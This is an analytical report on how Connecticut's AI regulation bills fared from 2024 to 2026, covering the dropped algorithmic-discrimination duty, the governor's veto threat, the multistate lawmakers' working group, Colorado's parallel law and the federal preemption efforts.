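Pluribus News' *Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov's veto threat* reported that Maroney promised a "better bill" with a "bigger coalition" after the first failure. He did win over some Republicans, including Senator Paul Cicarella, the senior Republican on the General Law Committee, who had spoken against the 2025 bill in the Judiciary Committee in early May. About a week later Cicarella backed the rewritten version, saying that it limited developers' and users' exposure to lawsuits. Four Republican senators co-sponsored the changes, and the amended bill received votes from all 25 Democrats and seven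 of the 11 Republicans, according to CT Mirror.

Passing the bill meant dropping the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which had been the bill's main purpose. Senator Gary Winfield, a New Haven Democrat, voted yes but told the chamber, "This bill has a glaring hole in it." He said the deleted provision had mattered to him and to other members of the Black and Puerto Rican Caucus.

The concession did not win over Governor Lamont, who was still worried on the day of the vote about "a patchwork quilt of regulations", with Connecticut's probably stricter than most. Government Technology described him as more amenable the next morning, after he had heard more about the changes. Ritter left it to the two sides to settle. In an interview with Craven (2025) for *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*, he asked, "Did they reach a deal?" and said he would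 love to run the bill if they had.

The 2025 bill stalled in the House. The last entry in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Bill History* (2025) is its arrival on the House calendar on 16 May, nearly three weeks before the session ended. Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney Responds to Senate Rejection of Federal Ban on State AI Laws* (2025) blamed Governor Lamont's veto threat. *AI Regulatory Measure Fails* (2025), from CBIA, which opposed the bill, similarly cited strong opposition from business and the Lamont administration.

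### Was existing law enough?

By 2025 the administration's main argument was that Connecticut already had the laws it needed. Lamont told Craven that the state's consumer protection laws were "really strong". O'Keefe wanted to strengthen existing rules instead of writing new ones, and CBIA said the state's discrimination laws already protected people. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, put the principle most clearly when it argued that companies should be free to release new products, then be held to established legal standards if they cause harm.

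The legal part of this argument is correct. In early 2026 Attorney General William Tong issued a memo confirming that the state's discrimination laws cover AI. The Connecticut Bankers Association soon cited the memo as a reason to question SB 5, although Tong supported the bill. But discrimination laws help only people who suspect discrimination, and the rejected applicant in Bridgeport would have had little reason to suspect it.

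The Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities strongly supported the 2025 bill. Its director told the committee that unintended bias required careful and consistent oversight. Because the commission handles discrimination complaints, its support is good evidence that existing law was not enough. The Chamber of Progress argued that no one can tell whether a human or an automated tool caused a discriminatory outcome, and proposed stronger civil-rights laws as the alternative. But a person complaining under those laws could face the same difficulty, so the Chamber's argument unintentionally supported the case that existing law was not enough.

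There was less evidence of actual harm. The commission gave examples of biased systems in hiring and translation, and Maroney cited evidence that some algorithms disfavour names that sound Black. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) cited press reports on recruiting software and mortgage decisions. These examples show that the problem exists, but not how often it happens in Connecticut. The Connecticut General Assembly's summary also doesn't record opponents giving any example of existing state law being used to catch a biased system.

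### Critics who wanted more

EPIC called the 2025 bill "a significant step" and supported it while suggesting stronger wording. Many of Maroney's other natural allies held back their support, even before the Senate's cuts:

- Consumer Reports wanted individuals to be able to sue, and objected to exemptions for whole industries and to the period companies had to fix violations.
- The American Civil Liberties Union of Connecticut pointed out that companies had to complete an impact assessment but did not have to correct the discrimination it revealed.
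- The state NAACP opposed the bill unless lawmakers closed its loopholes.
- The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, wanted detailed notices before a decision as well as after it.
- The Connecticut AFL-CIO, the state's union federation, wanted any use of AI in public work to be a compulsory subject of bargaining with state employees' unions.

The Connecticut Council on Freedom of Information criticized the 1,000-consumer threshold for reporting discrimination and said the 2025 draft was weaker than the 2024 one. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, called the 2025 draft "significantly more expansive". Both could be right, because the draft covered more technology while requiring less public disclosure.

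The changes that would have made these groups firm supporters, above all a right to sue, were also the most likely to harden Lamont and the business lobby against Maroney. When he instead made concessions to the bill's opponents in May 2025, he gained Republican votes he did not need to pass it in the Senate, and the bill lost the provision civil-rights advocates cared about most.

### What changed in 2026

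In the first days of the 2026 session, Tong, a new ally, appeared with Maroney at a press conference and backed many of the ideas in SB 5. SB 2 had covered several kinds of decisions by private companies, of which SB 5 covered only those about jobs.

Lawmakers narrowed even the employment rules during the session. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026), the version that the General Law Committee approved on 16 March let workers examine and correct third-party data that an employer had used in a decision about them. The final act omitted this right. Lawmakers also made some concessions to the New England Connectivity and Telecommunications Association, which had complained that employers would get no time to fix violations.

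Unions got less of what they wanted. The AFL-CIO, the teachers' union AFT and two branches of the Service Employees International Union asked for a right to sue, and the AFL-CIO also asked for impact assessments before employers used these tools. The act's employment rules include neither.

The other large change was that the bill now included Lamont's own proposals. In 2025 he had a separate innovation bill, and O'Keefe asked the committee to bring SB 2's wording into line with it. In April 2026 Maroney added to his bill parts of two others that the governor supported: SB 86, which included the regulatory sandbox, and HB 5037, on children's use of social media and chatbots. CT Mirror took this as a sign that Lamont was willing to tie the fate of his proposals to Maroney's. The House under Ritter had waited two years for Lamont and Maroney to agree, and it could now vote on the bill.

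Protecting children was a cause both men could easily explain. Senate Democrats cited minors whom AI companions had encouraged to attempt suicide, and a murder-suicide in Greenwich, Connecticut, linked to a chatbot. The victims in these cases were known, while people harmed by a biased hiring program may never find out about it. Critics of HB 5037, including parents and digital-rights groups, replied that parents should make these decisions and that platforms would have to collect more data about everyone to check ages. CT Mirror noted that lawmakers were trying to strengthen data privacy at the same time.

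The technology lobby still opposed the bill. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, argued that parts of SB 5 were unconstitutionally vague and that its age restrictions raised free-speech problems. It asked the committee to pass only the workforce provisions. CCIA (2026), which had only raised concerns about the broader 2024 bill, wrote to "respectfully oppose" SB 5. Its objections included the definitions of "frontier developer" and "artificial intelligence companion", terms that apply mainly to technology companies. SB 5 had moved much of the burden from Connecticut employers to technology companies, most of them based elsewhere, which probably made the bill easier to accept for a governor worried about local business.

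CBIA still called the employment rules unnecessary, and some senators complained that they had received the final text too late to read it. "I just got this bill," said Senator Rob Sampson. But in the House, several Republicans said the changes had dealt with their worries about small businesses. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Vote for SB-5 Roll Call Number 176* (2026) lists 32 of the 49 House Republicans in favour and the other 17 as the only votes against. The Republican leader, Vincent Candelora, voted in favour, though he had argued a year earlier that one state could not regulate AI.

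### What the participants credit

In *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, 2026), Lamont, Tong and Maroney present the act as their joint work and say that federal inaction made it necessary. Lamont talks mostly about children and social media, and he and Maroney both praise the balance between protection and innovation. None of them mentions the duties Maroney gave up.

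Federal inaction is the weakest of these explanations. Congress had not passed a general AI law in 2024 or 2025 either, and in those years Lamont concluded that Connecticut should wait for other states. His own view of the risk had since changed, at least where children were concerned.

Narrower duties clearly helped with House Republicans, but they cannot fully explain why the bill passed. Lamont had rejected a bill without the discrimination duty in 2025. That bill still covered loans and housing as well as jobs, so the further cuts in 2026 may have mattered to him. The 2026 bill also contained his social media rules and his sandbox, so he could not have vetoed it without vetoing those too.

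## How did Connecticut work with other states, and how did Washington respond?

Maroney shared Lamont's worry about 50 states each setting their own AI rules, and from 2023 he tried to get lawmakers in other states to write bills similar to his. Colorado passed one. The effort also caught the attention of Republicans in Washington, who spent much of 2025 and 2026 looking for ways to override state AI laws.

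### A network of state lawmakers

The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group grew out of work on state privacy laws. While writing Connecticut's privacy act, Maroney began comparing notes with Robert Rodriguez, a Democratic state senator who was working on Colorado's. Without such contacts, legislators get stuck in their own "state silo," he told a late 2023 conference held by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

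Maroney first described his plan for a multistate AI working group in May 2023, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. More than 60 lawmakers from over half the states began meeting that September, the same month as Connecticut's own working group. By October 2024, the multistate group had more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states.

The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a Washington think tank that gets most of its money from the private sector, convened the meetings. Maroney chaired a steering committee of seven Democrats, three Republicans (from Alaska, Florida and Texas) and an official from California's privacy agency. The committee chose the topics. Open sessions with outside experts alternated with closed ones for lawmakers and their staff, and participants could not reveal who had said what, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's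 *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* page.

Officially, the group did not promote any particular bill, but its members discussed bills in detail. In January 2025, a law fellow from EPIC (2025) spoke to them about the Connecticut and Texas bills and urged them to let individuals sue. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers* describes comments on those two bills and on a "multi-state framework" for lawmakers in other states to use.

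In December 2024, 62 lawmakers from 32 states, including Maroney and four others from Connecticut, signed an open letter published by IAPP. They agreed that AI policy should build on strong privacy laws, that people have a right to know when AI makes a consequential decision about them, and that humans must be able to oversee important systems. They cited Colorado's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination as an example of recent law, but did not list such a duty among their shared beliefs. Connecticut's working group had also not endorsed the most demanding part of Maroney's programme. The signers promised draft model bills by early January 2025, and said no member was endorsing anyone else's model.

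### What a shared definition can do

Maroney told Pluribus News that lawmakers had heard "loud and clear" from the technology industry that it disliked a patchwork of state laws. He wanted lawmakers to agree on concepts and definitions early and let each state adapt the rest.

A company might sell interview-scheduling software in three states that define regulated software differently. One state covers any software that "facilitates" a hiring decision, another only software that is a "substantial factor" in it, and the third only software that is a "controlling factor". The product is probably covered in the first state and not in the third, and the company would need a lawyer to determine whether it is covered in the second. If the states shared a definition, the company would have to answer that question only once, even if each state required different notices.

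*U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024), by three staff members of the Future of Privacy Forum, traced the term "substantial factor" to Connecticut's 2024 bill. Colorado adopted the term within weeks and defined it, and the Connecticut Senate largely reused that definition in its 2025 amendment.

The phrase was a compromise. Industry found it unclear, Rice and colleagues reported, and civil-rights groups thought it too weak. Those groups worried even more about narrower tests, which a company could avoid by having a person rubber-stamp the software's choice. New York City's hiring law uses a similar phrase, "substantially assist or replace", and researchers who checked 391 employers there found that only 18 had posted the required bias audit. Copying an unclear definition into more states' laws makes those laws uniform but not much easier to follow.

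### The fight over the Future of Privacy Forum

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, was the network's main critic. In *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, Ball (2025) listed a dozen states with bills similar to Colorado's and named the forum and its multistate group as the immediate cause. He argued that the forum largely helped export European technology regulation to American legislatures. He wrote that nearly every legislator on the steering committee had introduced such a bill, and that forum staff had published broadly supportive articles about these bills.

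Ball has good textual evidence that Virginia's bill borrowed from the EU's AI Act. The bill exempted systems that perform "a narrow procedural task", and its other three exemptions also follow the Act almost phrase by phrase. But the similarity does not show who copied the text. Connecticut's working group had openly recommended aligning with European law in early 2024, so state lawmakers did not need a think tank to introduce European wording covertly. Ball himself conceded that it was impossible to say who had led the drafting.

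On 24 January 2025 Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute confronted the forum's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, on social media about the forum's role. Polonetsky called the forum a "neutral facilitator". On 25 February he announced that the forum would stop supporting the group because "misperceptions" about the group could damage the forum's non-partisan reputation.

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Polonetsky on 7 April. In the letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), he accused the forum of hiding its work for the Biden administration and asked how far federal grants had influenced its work with the states. He gave the forum two weeks to provide the names of staff who had worked with the multistate group, a list of the group's meetings since January 2024 and their attendees, and a large set of documents.

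Cruz's claim about the forum's website was well founded. In February 2024 the forum announced two federal grants there under a headline about advancing the White House's executive order on AI. After President Trump rescinded that order, the forum changed the headline to one about privacy technology.

Cruz had much less evidence about the states. Polonetsky had already said that the grants did not fund the multistate group and that over 90% of the forum's money was private. The group had been meeting for five months when the grants arrived, so the grants cannot have launched it, and Cruz offered no evidence that they paid for it later. In a footnote, he listed Virginia's and Texas's bills among "state AI laws developed with FPF's assistance", but neither was a law. Governor Glenn Youngkin had vetoed Virginia's, and the sponsor of the Texas bill, Giovanni Capriglione, had replaced it with a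 much weaker version, according to the R Street Institute's article *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for 'hiding' work*. Polonetsky denied any role in the Texas bill and pointed out that Capriglione, a Republican, had written it with a conservative think tank.

Still, the forum did more than the term "neutral facilitator" suggests. Rice and colleagues wrote that it had "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals". Maroney also had a formal tie to it. He joined the leadership council of its AI centre in June 2024, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *State Senator James Maroney Joins Leadership Council of Future of Privacy Forum* (2024). Most likely, legislators wrote the bills and exchanged them with each other, and forum staff gave them a good deal of expert help. Some in industry also supported the legislators. Workday, a large seller of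 hiring software, endorsed the group's efforts while facing a lawsuit alleging that one of its own tools discriminated.

### Did Princeton take over the group?

Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy held the first meeting of a State AI Policy Forum on 26 September 2025. As in the multistate group, legislators on a steering committee choose the topics, and participants may not attribute what they hear.

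Sources disagree about whether Princeton's State AI Policy Forum is the same body as the earlier group. AI CERTs' *Interstate coordination accelerates AI policy harmonization*, a blog post from a company that sells AI certificates, says Princeton took over as convener after the Future of Privacy Forum left and Maroney continued to lead the steering committee, but it gives no evidence. Princeton's own notice, Kshirsagar (2025), *The State AI Policy Forum*, calls the forum "inaugural" and does not mention the earlier group. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* calls it a "new multi-state legislative group" that offers a fresh start.

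The forum is therefore best treated as a new body, though some of the same people probably attend. Its aims are also more modest, since Princeton describes it as a place for building knowledge "rather than outcomes". Members of the older group were still organising together in May 2025, after its convener had left.

### Colorado's law and Connecticut's bill

Colorado's SB 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, became law in May 2024, days after Connecticut's bill failed. Rodriguez sponsored it, and Pluribus News described Maroney's bill as its model. Both texts divided companies into developers and deployers and required reasonable care to protect against algorithmic discrimination in high-risk systems. Both also required risk programmes, impact assessments and annual reviews. Connecticut's committee text also regulated general-purpose models and synthetic content, which Colorado's law barely addressed.

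Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, a Democrat like Lamont, had many of the same doubts but signed his state's bill anyway. He complained of a "complex compliance regime" and urged legislators to simplify it before it took effect. Colorado's duties were not due to start until February 2026, which gave legislators time to change the law before companies had to comply. The March 2024 text of Connecticut's bill would have applied from July 2025. Maroney had also expected to revise his law every year, but Lamont would not sign on those terms.

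Colorado took two years to revise its 2024 law, which never took effect. A state task force reported in January 2025 that interested parties agreed only on minor changes and were in "firm disagreement" over "substantial factor", the phrase that had come from Connecticut. Polis called a special session that August, and legislators postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. Then a working group proposed a narrower version, and Rodriguez himself introduced most of it as SB 26-189, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026). Clark Hill's *Long Saga of Colorado AI Act Appears to Have Come to Close* (2026) reported that the bill passed 57–6 in the House and 34–1 in the Senate. Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, thirteen days before Lamont signed Connecticut's act.

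Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the Trump administration's efforts to preempt state laws and the EU's agreement to delay its own AI Act among the signs of growing concern about overregulation.

| | Colorado, SB 26-189 | Connecticut, 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Private decisions covered | Jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education | Jobs |
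| When the software counts | It "materially influences" the decision | It makes the decision or is a "substantial factor" |
| Duty to check for bias | None | None for private companies |
| After a refusal | Explanation, correction of data, human review | No new rights |
| Duties start | 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays them | 1 October 2027 |

Both states have dropped the duty that Maroney and Rodriguez started with, and both now rely on notices and existing discrimination law. Colorado kept more of the original. According to Holland & Knight (2026), a rejected job applicant there will be able to correct inaccurate data and ask for a review by someone who can overrule the software, though only where this is commercially reasonable. Connecticut's 2026 act gives job applicants only a notice. It adds nothing for loans and housing, although the state's amended privacy act lets some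 people question automated decisions.

The final text of Connecticut's act contains no right to an explanation, correction or appeal, although Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave* credits it with all three. The firm's section-by-section account describes only notices, so the summary in the article probably reflects an earlier draft.

The two states also no longer share a definition, since Colorado replaced "substantial factor" with "materially influence" and Connecticut kept the original term. Their sponsors had worked together since their privacy bills and still could not keep a common definition, so Maroney's method looks like a weak way to prevent a patchwork of state laws.

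### Washington tries to override the states

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Commerce Committee added a moratorium to the federal budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years. Members of the multistate group began drafting a letter opposing the moratorium. Katie Fry Hester, a Democratic senator from Maryland and a member of the group's steering committee, was contacting Republicans who had signed the December letter, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium*. She argued that states should be the "laboratories of innovation" for governing AI. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Virginia delegate also on the steering committee, thought ten years was far too long for a technology that changes so fast.

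On 1 July the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Maroney responded to the vote less than a month after his own bill had failed in the state legislature. If the moratorium had survived, Connecticut could not have enforced most of that bill until 2035, even if it had passed.

Republicans in Congress tried again in November to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order instead. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so this one puts pressure on states. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", told the Commerce Department to list problematic ones, and threatened to withhold broadband money and other grants. The White House said it would leave alone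 laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

Levy (2026) found in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* that six months later there was no sign the administration had sued a state or withheld money under the order. The order had more effect on Republican states. A Utah bill stalled after the White House sent legislators a one-sentence message that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and Florida's House speaker cited Trump when his chamber refused to take up Governor Ron DeSantis's AI proposals. Connecticut still passed SB 5. The bill's rules on children's use of chatbots and social media fit the White House's exception, but its hiring and whistleblower rules may not.

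### The case for one national rule

The argument for a single federal standard is stronger than the one for the moratorium. Software crosses state lines, and a company that cannot cheaply build separate versions will tend to follow the strictest law everywhere. A small state could then set the rules for people in other states, who never voted for its legislators. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told Privacy Daily that Congress has responsibilities for interstate commerce and that a "hodgepodge" of state rules would be a bad outcome.

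The costs could be large, too. Ball cited an estimate that the EU's AI Act would add up to 17% to corporate spending on AI, though the estimate predates ChatGPT and concerns a different law from the state bills. The worry has outlasted the broad discrimination bills. In August 2026, OpenAI warned of confusion from a Massachusetts proposal for the strictest state safeguards in the country, according to Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*.

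The moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them with a national one. Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, said the case for preemption would be better if Congress had passed its own AI law. Supporters replied that ten years would give Congress time to study the technology. Senators had already held nine forums on AI in 2023, and Congress had still not passed a general law when the moratorium was proposed, so easing the pressure that states put on Congress probably would not have made it act sooner.

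A bipartisan draft in June 2026 came closer to trading federal rules for limits on state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a federal framework that would override state AI laws for three years, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Levy described "withering criticism" of the draft from key members of both parties. The newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reported that Trahan had revised her bill by early December, and that neither it nor the other two major proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws.

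The White House order still stands. EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC is right about presidents. A federal agency can sometimes override state law, but only with power from Congress.

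### Following Illinois

On 7 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a law regulating the most powerful AI models. Like earlier laws in California and New York, it requires large developers to have protocols for preventing catastrophes such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack. Illinois added a requirement that an independent auditor check whether developers follow their own policies. The bill had passed almost unanimously.

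The next day Maroney, Senate President Martin Looney and Majority Leader Bob Duff called for Connecticut to pass "stricter public safety requirements for AI developers" in 2027. They argued in Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Sens. Looney, Duff, and Maroney Praise Illinois Passage of Tough A.I. Law* (2026) that states had to protect their own citizens because Congress was doing nothing. They described the Illinois law as covering harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 million in property damage. The $1 million figure is probably an error for $1 billion, the threshold in both California's law and Connecticut's whistleblower section.

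A law like Illinois's would fill the largest gap in that section by making developers themselves plan for catastrophic risks. It should also be easier to align with other states' laws than the discrimination bills were. Connecticut already uses the same thresholds as California for computing power, revenue and deaths, so a developer that complies with California's law would know whether Connecticut's rules applied to it.

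The 2026 act's working group first met around the start of September. Its chairs include Maroney and Representative Roland Lemar, who both signed the 2024 letter. Members agreed to decide which existing state AI laws to continue and which to stop, and to identify new ones to start, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Connecticut's AI Working Group Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026). The announcement did not mention frontier models or Illinois. But the group must propose legislation on general-purpose models by 1 February 2027, so it is the obvious place to turn the senators' idea into a bill.
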